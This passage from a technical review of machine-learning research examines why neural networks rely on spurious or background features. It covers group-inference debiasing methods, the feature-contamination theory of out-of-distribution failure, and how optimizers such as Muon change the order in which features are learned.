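Qiu and colleagues stopped training after every epoch, inferred the minority group with several methods, and compared each result with the true group. They mainly used the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both groups divided by the number in at least one. A perfect match scores 1, and labeling every example as minority scores 1 − q, which is 0.1 for the staircase task.

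Early scores on staircases would be low if, for example, a network had learned only the first input of each staircase and gave these inputs equal weight. It would get an example wrong when both inputs point to the wrong label, which happens for about 25% of the minority and 15% of the majority. Because the majority is nine times as large, most of the mistakes would be majority examples. Using the mistakes to identify the minority would therefore give a Jaccard score of about 0.1, which is no better than labeling every example as minority.

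Just Train Twice and SPARE identified the minority on parities, colored digits and Waterbirds. On the harder staircase task, and on images that paired cats or dogs with vehicles, their highest Jaccard score at any epoch was below 0.5.

Qiu and colleagues then trained a second network with extra copies of the best inferred group from any epoch. Picking the best group favors the methods, since it requires knowing the true groups. Worst-group accuracy still did not improve. It was 42% on the staircase task and 53% on the images, about the same as guessing.

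Four debiasing methods lowered accuracy on balanced data from about 78% to between 34% and 64% on staircases, and from about 69% to between 39% and 58% on the images. An accuracy below 50% means the network tended to give the opposite of the answer the core feature indicates. One possible cause is that the early network had already learned part of the core feature. If a method then repeats the examples the early network got wrong often enough in training, the second network learns to give the opposite of the early network's answers, including those that were right because of the core feature.

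The failure of group inference on staircases is evidence against the claim that networks always learn the spurious feature first. But spurious features can still do lasting harm. Biased staircases lower the network's accuracy by ten points, so the correlation can make the network learn the core feature less well even without a phase in which it has learned only the spurious one.

### Are the benchmarks too easy?

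Qiu and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks have a "crucial dataset bias". Waterbirds, colored digits and the images stacked with digits all pair a very easy spurious feature with a much harder core feature, so networks learn the two at clearly separate times, as these methods require. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the methods work when the two features are similarly hard to learn.

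The methods also did poorly at finding the minority in the real data sets that Qiu and colleagues tested. This result is harder to interpret because, in online comments or sentence pairs, the spurious feature is often a word that also affects the meaning. The core and spurious features therefore aren't separate, and even human annotators can disagree about the label.

A defender of SPARE can answer that the staircase counterexample doesn't refute its theorem, because staircases violate the theorem's data model. The corollary requires the gap between the groups to exceed the variation within them. But after the first step of learning on staircases, the core feature's contribution has the right sign for about 60% of the examples in a class and the wrong sign for the rest. This variation is as large as the effect of the spurious feature, so the outputs can't form one cluster per group.

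Users can partly check the condition without group labels. A low silhouette score indicates that the outputs do not fall into distinct clusters. A high score shows that clusters exist but not that they match the spurious feature, so someone still has to look at the examples, as Yang and colleagues did for the insect images. If the check fails, SPARE's theory gives no other way to find the minority.

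### Starting on balanced data

Progressive Data Expansion, a two-stage method from Deng and colleagues, requires group labels from the start, so it does not need to infer groups.

1. In the warm-up, the network trains on a subset with equal numbers from all groups. The smallest group sets the size, so for Waterbirds this means 4 × 56 = 224 images.
2. In the expansion, the method adds a small random batch of the remaining data, trains for a while, adds another batch, and continues until it has used everything.

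The warm-up uses the fact that the spurious weight gets no gradient at q = 0.5, while the core weight still grows.

The expansion brings the imbalance back, and Deng and colleagues rely on momentum to keep the network moving toward the core feature. With momentum, each update mixes the new gradient with a running average of earlier ones, and at the end of the warm-up that average points toward the core feature. But at the common momentum setting of 0.9, the warm-up gradients keep only about half a percent of their original weight after 50 steps.

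The network's existing margins probably protect it for longer. If the core feature has raised them to 3, the gradient factor is about 0.05 instead of 0.5, so the spurious weight in the cubic model takes about ten times as long to start growing quickly. This only delays the spurious feature. The method finally selects the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which may come from before the spurious feature has caught up.

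Deng and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy was on average 2.8% higher than with the best earlier method, and that training was up to ten times faster. This supports the view that group imbalance gives the spurious feature its early advantage, and that what a network learns first affects the final model. It does not show that the two features are learned in separate phases, because balanced data remove the spurious gradient whether the network would have learned the spurious feature before the core one or alongside it.

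For the same reason, a balanced warm-up should also help on staircases, but a shortage of balanced data could limit the benefit. Qiu and colleagues' staircase training set has 60,000 examples and q = 0.9, so its largest balanced subset has about 12,000.

### Scoring the two features separately

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* starts from a problem with common methods for choosing informative training examples, many of which rate an example's difficulty by its loss. If the spurious feature dominates early in training, as in the paper's spiked model, this score mostly reflects the background, and an ordinary gull can rank as harder than a rare bird because the gull appears on land.

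The method trains two networks to obtain two scores. The first network is meant to learn only the spurious feature. After each epoch, every example gets the weight e^(−loss/median loss), so examples with a low loss count most in the next epoch. An example with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with five times that loss has a weight below 0.01. If the network learns the spurious feature early, this weighting concentrates training on the majority and strengthens the bias.

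The method then freezes the first network and trains a second one, adding the logarithms of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs before computing the loss. Suppose the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on majority examples and 0.05 on minority ones. This adds 2.9 to every majority margin and subtracts 2.9 from every minority margin. When the second network starts training, its gradient factors are then 0.05 for majority examples and 0.95 for minority ones. With 19 majority examples for each minority one, the two groups contribute equally to the gradient, and the spurious feature no longer gives a training signal. Progressive Data Expansion creates the same condition in its warm-up, but this method does so without group labels.

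The balance depends on the first network's confidence. If its probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the minority would influence the second network about five times as much as the majority, and the second network would start to associate water with landbirds. The weighting in the first stage encourages this overconfidence. The paper uses the two networks only to score examples, so this error would affect which examples are chosen but wouldn't directly cause wrong predictions.

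Each score is the sum of an example's losses over one network's training epochs. The method uses both scores to choose a small set of examples for ordinary training. With 10% of the Waterbirds images, or about 480, worst-group accuracy rose by 11.33% over a standard network. Waterbirds has about 240 minority images, so a set of this size could be split evenly between minority and majority images. The gain could come mostly from finding the minority images rather than from measuring how hard each bird is to recognize.

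Like Just Train Twice, this method depends on the network learning the spurious feature first. On staircase data, the examples with low early loss would be those that a network can label correctly from partial knowledge of both features. Training on them would teach the first network part of the core feature, and training would then push the second network less strongly to learn it.

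## Failure without any spurious correlation

Just Train Twice, SPARE and similar methods look for minority examples. If no feature is spuriously correlated with the label, there are no minority examples to find, but a network can still fail when the background changes. Zhang and colleagues explain such failures by feature contamination, in which neurons learn core features together with a background feature that carries no information about the label. They argue that spurious correlations leave much of the OOD failure on standard benchmarks unexplained, so some other factor must matter more.

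### Students of robust teachers

The paper begins with an experiment on networks that already perform well when the data changes. The main example is CLIP, a family of image models trained on a large collection of captioned images from the web. Such a network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, on which a simple classifier can be trained. If standard training fails because it steers networks toward the wrong representation, training a new network to copy the right one should fix the problem.

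Zhang and colleagues used a pretrained network as the teacher and a randomly initialized network with the same architecture as the student. They trained the student to minimize the distance between its representation and the teacher's on the benchmark's ordinary training images. They then froze both networks, fitted a linear classifier to each representation on the same training data, and tested both classifiers on ordinary and changed data. They repeated this for six pretrained models and eight data sets with changed test data, five of them variants of ImageNet.

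The students did better on changed data than standard networks with similar accuracy on unchanged data, but much worse than their teachers. On the ImageNet variants, they closed only about half of the average robustness gap between standard networks and the teachers.

The clearest cases are the four ResNet CLIP models, whose students matched them on ordinary ImageNet images. The table shows the published scores averaged over the four model-student pairs.

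| Test images | Teacher's lead over student, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.3 |
| ImageNetV2, a new collection made to resemble the original | 1.1 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and places | 6.6 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 13.4 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because they fool standard networks | 13.5 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 15.8 |

In Camelyon17, a set of tissue scans, the student also matched its teacher on ordinary data but trailed it by 3 points on scans from a new hospital.

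The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the student also did worse on ordinary data. The student of a CLIP model with a transformer architecture scored 5.8 points lower than its teacher on ordinary ImageNet images and 20.5 lower on the changed ones. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the student scored 17.0 points lower on ordinary data and 18.6 lower on changed data, so most of the drop on changed data could come from the student copying the teacher poorly. On DomainNet, where the changed images were sketches, the student scored 9.1 points lower on ordinary data and 17.8 lower on the sketches.

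### Does a robust target rule out a shortcut?

Zhang and colleagues accept that a teacher's representation may contain spurious correlations, but argue that these can't explain the gap between teacher and student because they would affect both.

This argument covers only correlations that the student inherits from the teacher. A student can also learn new ones, because many functions of an image agree with the teacher on the training images. Suppose one number in the teacher's representation is high whenever a bird has webbed feet. If most such birds in the training set appear on water, the student can predict this number fairly well from the water. It then relies on the background even though the teacher does not.

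Similarly, the labels in Waterbirds depend only on the bird, so they are a perfectly robust target, but networks trained to predict them still use the background. A representation is a richer target than a label, which may be why the students beat standard networks, but a student trained to match a robust representation isn't guaranteed to be robust.

Another possible explanation is that CLIP had already seen images like those in the test sets. Zhang and colleagues reject it because Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and others had found that CLIP stayed robust when trained without close matches to the test images. Later work weakens this reply. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that at least 6.4% of the images in that pruned training set, or about 12 million, were still renditions, such as sketches and paintings. In ImageNet's training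 set, from which the students learned, at least 0.4% were renditions, or about 5,000 images.

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP only on natural images, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Training on renditions may therefore explain part of the teachers' large lead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. It is less likely to explain their 13.5-point lead on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs.

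The experiment shows that copying a robust representation on ordinary training images is not enough to make a network robust. New shortcuts, unfamiliar kinds of images or feature contamination could each have caused the gap. The argument that contamination is a distinct cause depends on a theory in which the other explanations cannot apply.

### A background that says nothing about the label

In the data model of Zhang and colleagues, each input is a sum of d₀ feature vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Some are core features and the rest are background features. Each input is generated in three steps:

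1. Choose the label y, +1 or −1, with equal probability.
2. For each feature j, draw a coefficient zⱼ between 0 and 1, independently of the label and of the other coefficients.
3. Multiply each core vector by y·zⱼ and each background vector by zⱼ, then add them all up.

At test time, the core features stay the same, but the background coefficients now lie between −1 and 0.

Suppose every training photograph of a bird has a warm tint. The strength of the tint varies between photographs but has nothing to do with the species. The test photographs have a cold tint. Knowing the tint doesn't help classify the birds, either in training or at test time.

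Core coefficients are positive apart from rare zeros, so the sign of any single core feature gives the label. The features occupy separate directions, so a classifier can ignore the background without losing accuracy. These properties rule out failures caused by spurious correlation, an uninformative core feature, or features that share directions in the input.

In a balanced version of Waterbirds, the training set covers both backgrounds for each kind of bird. The tint example differs because all its training images lie on one side of zero and all its test images lie on the other.

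### How neurons come to learn the background

The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. Its output weights are fixed at +1/m or −1/m, and SGD trains the hidden weights on fresh batches with slight weight decay. The loss is the hinge loss, max(1 − margin, 0), so all examples with a margin below 1 have equal weight in the gradient, and those with a margin above 1 contribute nothing.

A neuron with a positive output weight raises the score for waterbirds (y = +1). An example changes the neuron's hidden weights only if it activates the neuron. When it does, training adds a waterbird's input to those weights and subtracts a landbird's input from them.

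Waterbird and landbird examples both raise the core weights. A landbird's core entries are negative, so subtracting them increases the weights. The background entries are positive in both classes, so waterbirds raise the background weights and landbirds lower them.

Let μ be the average coefficient, p₁ the share of waterbirds on which the neuron is active, and p₂ the share of landbirds. While all margins are below 1, the average push on one weight, leaving out the factor η/m, is about

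core: ½·μ·(p₁ + p₂)

background: ½·μ·(p₁ − p₂).

The ½ appears because each class makes up half the data. The formulas treat a neuron's activity as independent of any single coefficient, which is reasonable when there are many features. The table uses μ = 0.5.

| Neuron | p₁ | p₂ | Core push | Background push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, average at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ReLU, partly specialized | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.275 | 0.125 |
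| ReLU, specialized | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the start, a neuron's random weights may favor either class, so the background push averages to zero across all neurons. The core push is positive whichever class the neuron favors. As the core weights grow, the neuron responds more to waterbirds and less to landbirds.

Zhang and colleagues call this difference activation asymmetry. They prove that, for each class, a constant fraction of the neurons soon become active on nearly all examples of that class and almost no examples of the other class. The proof tracks neurons whose random starting weights already favor that class.

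Once a neuron has specialized, landbirds no longer cancel the effect of waterbirds on its background weights. The background push is then 0.245, almost equal to the core push of 0.25. A linear neuron responds to every input, so the two classes keep canceling each other out and the background push stays at zero.

Neurons with a negative output weight go through the same process with the classes exchanged. They learn negative core weights, because they respond to landbirds, but their background weights are positive too. Every specialized neuron therefore responds more strongly when the familiar tint is present.

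### What the shift does to the output

For a neuron specialized to one class, let C be the core features' average contribution to its weighted sum on that class, and let B be the background's. In training, the sum averages C + B on the neuron's own class and −C + B on the other class. If B is smaller than C, the neuron is active on its own class and usually inactive on the other.

Reversing the background changes the sum on the neuron's own class to C − B. The core features are unchanged, but the neuron responds less to them, and it stops activating if B is larger than C. The background can therefore mask the core features even though it carries no information about the label.

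The size of B depends on the number of background features. Zhang and colleagues used 32 core and 32 background features in their simulation, so B would equal C if each background weight grew as fast as each core weight. But as B approaches C, the neuron starts to respond to the other class again, which reduces the background push. Under the formulas above, B should settle at about 0.8 times C.

The next table shows the effect of different shifts when B is 0.8 or 0.2 times C. It assumes that all neurons for a class have the same weights and ignores variation between images. Both networks have a margin of 1 on training data.

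| Background at test time | Margin, B = 0.8C | Hinge loss | Margin, B = 0.2C | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Twice as strong | 1.11 | 0 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Absent | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Reversed | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Reversed and twice as strong | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The loss therefore rises even if the background is removed rather than flipped in sign, because the neurons have come to depend on it for part of their activity. Strengthening the familiar background does no harm in this calculation, since it mostly raises the sums of both kinds of neuron.

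Nagarajan and colleagues found that brightening a line present in every image did not reduce accuracy when the line had its own color channel. This need not contradict feature contamination, because a brighter line is only a stronger version of the background seen in training. Removing the line or reversing its contrast would have been a better test.

The margin in the table never becomes negative. A reversed background deactivates the neurons for the right class without activating those for the wrong one, so the output shrinks toward zero. Reversing a spurious feature can do more harm, because it pushes the output toward the wrong answer. In this two-class model, contamination alone weakens predictions and, at worst, reduces them to guesses. With many classes, as in ImageNet, a weakened score for the right class could more easily fall below the score for another class.

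### The theorems on risk and on linear networks

Zhang and colleagues prove that as the number of features grows, the trained network's average hinge loss approaches zero on data like the training data. On data with reversed backgrounds, the loss is of constant order, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that if the network is made linear by replacing each ReLU with the identity function, its background weights stay about as small as their random starting values.

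The result for reversed backgrounds is weaker than it first appears because it concerns the hinge loss, which can be high even when a network classifies every example correctly. In the table above, reversing the background when B is 0.8 times C gives a loss of 0.89 but leaves the average margin positive.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the failure remains large as the number of features grows, because it shows that the loss is constant only up to logarithmic factors, which allows the loss to fall slowly to zero. The theorem assumes that core features outnumber background features by a factor proportional to log d₀. Since the individual weights grow at similar rates, B/C should be roughly 1/log d₀. If we take the unknown constants to be 1, the loss on reversed backgrounds is about 0.25 with a thousand features and 0.13 with a million.

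The simulation shows a larger effect. The loss on ordinary data quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on reversed backgrounds stayed high. But the theorem does not cover the simulation's settings, which had as many background features as core ones and inputs with only 256 entries. The theorem requires more than d₀² entries, which is 4,096 for 64 features. The simulation is still evidence that contamination can be severe when there are many background features.

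The contrast with linear networks depends on balanced classes. In Waterbirds, 23% of the training images show waterbirds and 77% show landbirds. A background feature with an average coefficient of 0.5 would then receive a push of 0.5 × (0.23 − 0.77), or about −0.27, even in a linear network. The feature is still uncorrelated with the label, but the network can use it as a constant that favors the more common class. A separate constant term, or bias, could have the same effect.

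In other simulations, Zhang and colleagues relaxed several assumptions. They trained both layers, added trainable biases, used the AdamW optimizer, and made the label depend nonlinearly on the core features. Networks with ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh activations all learned the background features and had a high loss when the background changed. In another simulation, the network had to output the core coefficients themselves, as a student copying an ideal teacher would. The ReLU network again learned the background, but the linear network did not.

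### A background that averages zero

All of these pushes on the background are proportional to μ, the background's average coefficient in training, so the main cause of contamination disappears if μ is zero.

A smaller effect could remain, because a neuron that already has some weight on a background feature is slightly more likely to be active when that feature has the matching sign. This pushes the weight further from zero on examples from the neuron's own class and back toward zero on examples from the other class. When the background averages zero, the neuron's average sums on the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign, so these effects also nearly cancel.

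This suggests a simple remedy for the paper's own data, which is to subtract the average training image from every input. The core features average zero over the two balanced classes, so they are unaffected. The background coefficients now vary around zero, so training puts little weight on them. When the background later reverses, its coefficients move far from zero, but their weights are still small. On this data, the failure therefore depends on preprocessing as well as on the ReLU.

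Subtracting the average image may not help a deep network as much as a two-layer one. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so features in later layers can have positive averages even when the input pixels do not. Normalization between layers could remove some of these averages. The two-layer theory doesn't show how much contamination would remain.

Whether a background averages zero also depends on how the network encodes it. A single feature that is +1 for water and −1 for land averages zero at q = 0.5. Two features, one for the presence of water and one for land, each average 0.5. A specialized neuron would then learn positive weights on both. Since every familiar image contains either water or land, this does no harm until a bird appears somewhere else, such as against a plain wall.

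Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on bird images with only gray backgrounds, and these networks failed on natural backgrounds for a different reason. Natural backgrounds were absent from this training, so they could not have affected its weight updates. The networks could already respond to natural scenes because they had been pretrained on other images. Poor performance on new backgrounds is therefore not enough to identify contamination, even when there is no spurious correlation.

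### Learned together, not first

In the four-claim argument, the network learns the spurious feature before the core feature. In feature contamination, learning the background features depends on learning the core features. The background weights start to grow systematically only after the core weights have made the neurons favor one class. From then on, the same neurons learn both kinds of feature at similar rates.

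In the proof, activation asymmetry appears after about m/(η√d) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the input length. The core and background contributions become large after about m/(ηd₀) steps. When d is much larger than d₀², the neurons therefore specialize well before either contribution is large, and most learning of both kinds of feature happens afterward.

In the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the order is reversed because the spurious weight is pushed from the first step. This push vanishes at q = ½. Feature contamination would not replace it, because the spurious input is then +1 as often as −1 in each class and averages zero.

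The two mechanisms can also act together. Suppose a background feature is correlated with the label, with an average coefficient of 0.7 in a neuron's own class and 0.3 in the other. The pushes are then as follows.

| Average coefficient in own class and other class | Linear neuron | Specialized ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.245 |

Removing the correlation eliminates the push toward the spurious feature on the linear neuron, but reduces it by less than a third on the specialized one. A specialized neuron receives almost all its gradient from one class, so it learns features typical of that class, even those equally typical of the other. Balancing the groups would therefore leave much of the contamination in place.

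Retraining the last layer might not remove the contamination either. In Qiu and colleagues' explanation, retraining works because core and spurious features have separate neurons. But a contaminated neuron adds the core and background features together before its ReLU. A new output weight can scale the neuron's response, but it cannot remove the background from the sum or restore a response that the ReLU has set to zero.

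Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting weight updates to the directions of the core features. This would work in their model, but it requires knowing those directions, and they leave open how to find them.

In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) analyze a different way to select a classifier. They prove that a classifier that depends on few features can generalize to changed data if the training and test distributions overlap enough on both the relevant features and the features the classifier uses. All other features may change arbitrarily.

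In the data model of Zhang and colleagues, the sparsest accurate classifier uses a single core feature, so reversing the background does not affect it. SGD instead finds a network that spreads its weight over all the core and background features. The guarantee doesn't cover this network because the background's training and test coefficients do not overlap. The training data contains the information needed for a robust classifier, but ordinary training doesn't favor the classifier that uses the fewest features.

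### Signs of contamination in deep networks

Zhang and colleagues looked for activation asymmetry in ResNet-50 and transformer networks trained on ImageNet. After training, most neurons were rarely active for most classes and often active for a few, as the theory predicts. But the asymmetry was already present with random weights in the later blocks of the ResNet and all blocks of the transformer, so it can't always be a result of learning core features.

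A second measure, neuron selectivity, compares a neuron's average activation on its strongest class with its average over all classes. Selectivity was higher in the students than in random networks, and it fell on changed data. Similarly, maps of the image regions that influenced a student's prediction showed that the main object had a strong influence in ordinary images and a weaker one after a change of style. Both results fit the idea that a changed background reduces the response to core features, but they would also fit a student that had never learned to recognize the object in the new style.

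A more controlled test used CIFAR-10 photographs with a brick-red border. The border was the same for every class, so it was uncorrelated with the label, and it didn't overlap the photograph. Zhang and colleagues trained one ResNet-32 on the original photographs and another on the bordered ones, then visualized the patterns that their late-layer filters responded to. The patterns from the second network had clearly different colors, with visible areas of red. This is good evidence that a deep network can learn an uncorrelated background. The visualizations don't show how much accuracy the network would lose if the border changed color.

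### The linearization conjecture

Some CLIP models are ResNets with ReLU activations, so if ReLU networks tend to mix core and background features, CLIP's robustness needs an explanation. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on sufficiently diverse data makes background features linear in the representation rather than removing them. In a linear representation, core and background features would occupy separate directions, so a classifier could use the core features and ignore the background. Changing the background would then no longer suppress the response to the core features.

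Zhang and colleagues tested part of this idea on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the first three styles, and trained linear classifiers on top of two frozen CLIP models using the same images. They used the sketches as out-of-distribution test data. To measure how clearly each representation separated the styles, they trained more linear classifiers to identify an image's style instead of its object.

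| Model | Object accuracy, familiar styles | Object accuracy, sketches | Error in identifying the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, transformer | 99.68% | 91.59% | 0.06% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.35% | 85.67% | 0.19% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 99.28% | 76.47% | 1.02% |

A linear classifier made fewer errors in identifying the style in the more robust models, which agrees with the conjecture that they keep background information in linear form. The differences are small, though, because the classifier could identify the style almost perfectly in all three models. The CLIP models also differ from the ordinary network in the amount and kind of their training data. That data probably included many sketches, and comparing only three models can't separate these influences.

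Zhang and colleagues also compared a CLIP ResNet-50 with its student and found more active neurons in CLIP's first residual block. They expected this if CLIP represents different features with different neurons, rather than with contaminated neurons that each respond to several features. But a network could have more active neurons for other reasons, and this comparison does not measure whether any neuron combines core and background features. A more direct test would vary only the background in images and check whether the response to the object stays the same in CLIP but shrinks in the student.

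## How far the results depend on the assumed data and training method

LaBonte and Muthukumar derive out-of-distribution failure from a spurious correlation, but Zhang and colleagues show that it can also arise without one. The two proofs are compatible because they assume different data. How much either explains about real images depends on which assumptions those images meet.

The table compares five analyses of networks with nonlinear neurons, all from since 2023. It leaves out the theorems for linear classifiers, linear activations and the NTK regime. Here d is the input length and η is the learning rate.

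| Analysis | Form of the features | Core feature always right | Separate directions | Minority share | Data | Loss | Changes to ordinary training | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One vector per class, one per background, plus noise | Yes, apart from noise | Yes, at right angles | Any in the first theorem, shrinking in the second | Fixed set | Squared error | None, but the analysis treats the network as linear | Until the best linear fit |
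| Deng and colleagues | One core vector, one spurious vector | Yes | Yes, in separate patches | Any share well below half | Fixed set | Logistic | Cubic activation, no output weights | Until the spurious weight takes off |
| Qiu and colleagues | Two parities, the spurious one of lower degree | Yes | Yes, in separate inputs | Any share below half | Enough examples to learn the spurious parity | Logistic, for the slowdown | Layer-wise training, then a network assumed to have split | The learning of the spurious feature, and one later moment |
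| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Product of two inputs against a single input | Yes | Yes, in separate inputs | Far below 1/log d | Fresh | Logistic | None | About log d/η steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Many core and many background vectors | Yes, apart from rare zeros | Yes, at right angles | No minority, since the background is uncorrelated | Fresh | Hinge, with weight decay | Fixed output weights | Until the loss on ordinary data is near zero |

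Of the five analyses, only LaBonte and Muthukumar's follows a nonlinear network through ordinary training of both layers, and it requires the strictest limit on the minority share. All five assume that the core feature predicts the label essentially perfectly and that the features lie in separate directions.

The second assumption is somewhat less restrictive than it looks. LaBonte and Muthukumar give each feature its own input entries, but they note that their results also hold after any rotation of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues state in footnotes that their results extend to features that are not at right angles and to backgrounds that correlate with the label.

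### When the core feature is sometimes wrong

If the core feature sometimes disagrees with the label, using the spurious feature too can reduce the training loss. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in a share r of examples, the spurious feature agrees in a share q, and their errors are independent. The output that minimizes logistic loss is then the sum of a core-feature term of size log(r/(1 − r)) and a spurious-feature term of size log(q/(1 − q)). The table uses q = 0.95 and assumes unlimited data and training time.

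| Core feature right | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Accuracy if every background is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Grows without limit | 1.5 | 100% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.9 | 99% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0% |

In the last line, the order of learning does not matter, because any method that minimizes the training loss ends up following the background. Theories of early learning predict failure on such data, but the failure is not evidence for the mechanism they propose. Pezeshki and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used colored digits, which are data of this kind because color predicted the training labels better than shape did.

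The middle line shows that even rare errors in the core feature double the spurious contribution that remains after long training. This happens because the examples on which the core feature fails keep a large gradient, and the spurious feature is right on 95% of them.

How much the network keeps relying on the background also depends on why the core feature sometimes disagrees with the label. Suppose the annotators mislabel some images at random, while the background follows the true class. Once the network can identify the true class from the core feature, the background adds no information about the label, so its best contribution is zero. Two data sets in which the core feature matches 99% of the labels can therefore lead to different amounts of lasting reliance on the background.

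### Overlapping features and several shortcuts

If the core and spurious vectors point partly in the same direction, learning one also increases the response to the other. For example, a core vector of length 1 and a spurious vector of length 3 might have a cosine of 0.3 between them. When the groups are balanced, a linear classifier's first gradient step points along the core vector. The classifier's response to the spurious feature is then 3 × 0.3, or 0.9, times its response to the core feature. Later steps can reduce this response, but balancing the groups would prevent it only if the vectors were at right angles. Zhang and colleagues chose features at right angles partly to rule out this effect. A related problem affected the ResNet that Nagarajan and colleagues tested on photographs with a line in one color channel.

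The analyses of spurious correlation also allow only one spurious feature. Real images can contain several, such as the background, the lighting and the season. Suppose each cue agrees with the label in 90% of examples, with independent errors. With three cues, a majority vote is right for 97.2% of examples, and all three cues are wrong for only 0.1%. With five cues, a majority vote is right for 99.1%.

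Several weak correlations can hold back the core feature as much as one strong correlation. In the calculation by Qiu and colleagues, a network that has fully learned one cue with q = 0.9 has 0.36 times its normal core gradient. Extending the calculation to the best combination of several such cues gives 0.10 for three cues and 0.03 for five, while a single cue with q = 0.99 gives 0.04. These figures assume that the network has learned all the cues and none of the core feature, and no theorem in the table shows that training reaches that state. Still, the majority share measured for one feature may greatly understate how much the spurious features together hold back the core feature.

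### More than one hidden layer

All five networks have one hidden layer, whose inputs do not change during training. In a deeper network, the earlier layers change the later layers' inputs during training and may mix features together. A theorem that assumes separate features in the input therefore does not guarantee separate features at later layers. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that learned features can be coupled in ways that a data model with well-separated features does not capture.

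Hermann and colleagues found that depth can also strengthen a network's preference for the more available feature. That result is consistent with the general idea of simplicity bias, but it does not establish whether large spurious margins suppress the core gradient in deep networks as they do in the XOR proof.

Changing the training method is a more direct test. If the network learns stronger features first because gradient descent moves faster along stronger directions, an optimizer without this property should change which feature the network uses.

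### Equal learning speeds with Muon

Muon is one such optimizer, and developers have used it to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) study the drawbacks that come with its speed in *To Use or not to Use Muon*.

The gradient of a weight matrix is also a matrix, which a singular value decomposition splits into components. Each component pairs an input direction with an output direction and has a size, called its singular value. Gradient descent moves the weights along each component in proportion to its size. Spectral gradient descent first sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so the weights move equally far along each of those components. Muon approximates this step using a running average of gradients, without computing the full decomposition.

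The effect on learning order is easiest to see in a linear network with two layers. Let s be the strength of a component in the data, and let u and v be its sizes in the two layers, so that the network's output contains it with size uv. For very small steps, gradient descent gives

du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv).

Under ordinary gradient descent, uv grows exponentially at a rate of 2s while it is small, so the strongest component is learned first. Under spectral gradient descent, u and v both grow at a constant rate of 1, so uv follows the same curve, t², for every component until it reaches that component's strength, s. Weaker components therefore finish first.

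The table shows two components with strengths 4 and 1, starting from u = v = 0.01. The time scales of the two methods can't be compared, because their step sizes mean different things.

| Time | Gradient descent, strong | Gradient descent, weak | Spectral, strong | Spectral, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.005 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.69 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

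If each feature were one component, learning them at equal speed would help a weak core feature keep up with a strong spurious one. But when the core feature is stronger, equal speed would remove a useful bias of gradient descent, which learns the weaker spurious feature more slowly.

Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit's class. In training, the digit and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs with either SGD or Muon, then tested it on images in which the pixel was missing or in the neighboring class's position.

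With the pixel at its standard brightness, the SGD network relied more on the digit and the Muon network more on the pixel. The SGD network's preference was stable over 100 epochs. When Dragutinović and colleagues varied the brightness, SGD did better with a faint pixel and Muon with a bright one. The same crossover appeared when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel. The remaining images had no pixel, rather than a misleading one, so they did not form a true minority group.

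The crossover is evidence that strength matters, because it goes in the predicted direction when one property of the data changes. A linear classifier on the last hidden layer could recover both features from both networks, so both networks had learned both features, and the optimizers differed in how much weight the output gave each one.

The evidence for the exact mechanism is weaker. In the linear theory, a component pairs inputs with outputs, and the digit and the pixel predict the same outputs. With a single output, they would form one component, and equalizing the singular values would leave the ratio of digit to pixel unchanged. The theorem therefore does not predict the experimental result. Dragutinović and colleagues instead treat each feature as if it had its own singular value and find that the resulting curves resemble the measured ones.

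The comparison also has practical limits. It used the best accuracy on images without a helpful pixel at any point in training, which nobody could know without such test images. Muon also ran with weight decay. Muon does not always get a network to use a weaker feature, since Yunis's network still relied on the digit in the stacked images.

Dragutinović and colleagues also looked for a drawback of Muon beyond spurious features. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes, but left steps of −2 out of the training data. The transformer trained with SGD learned to continue sequences with the missing step, and the one trained with Muon did not. But SGD's advantage disappeared when they used the cross-entropy loss (the multiclass form of the logistic loss), or added layer normalization or the usual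 fully connected layers. Since most language models have all three, this experiment provides little evidence about them.

### Large learning rates

The proofs also cover only learning rates small enough that training follows a smooth path. LaBonte and Muthukumar require a rate far below 1/log³ d, and Zhang and colleagues require one that shrinks polynomially as the number of features grows.

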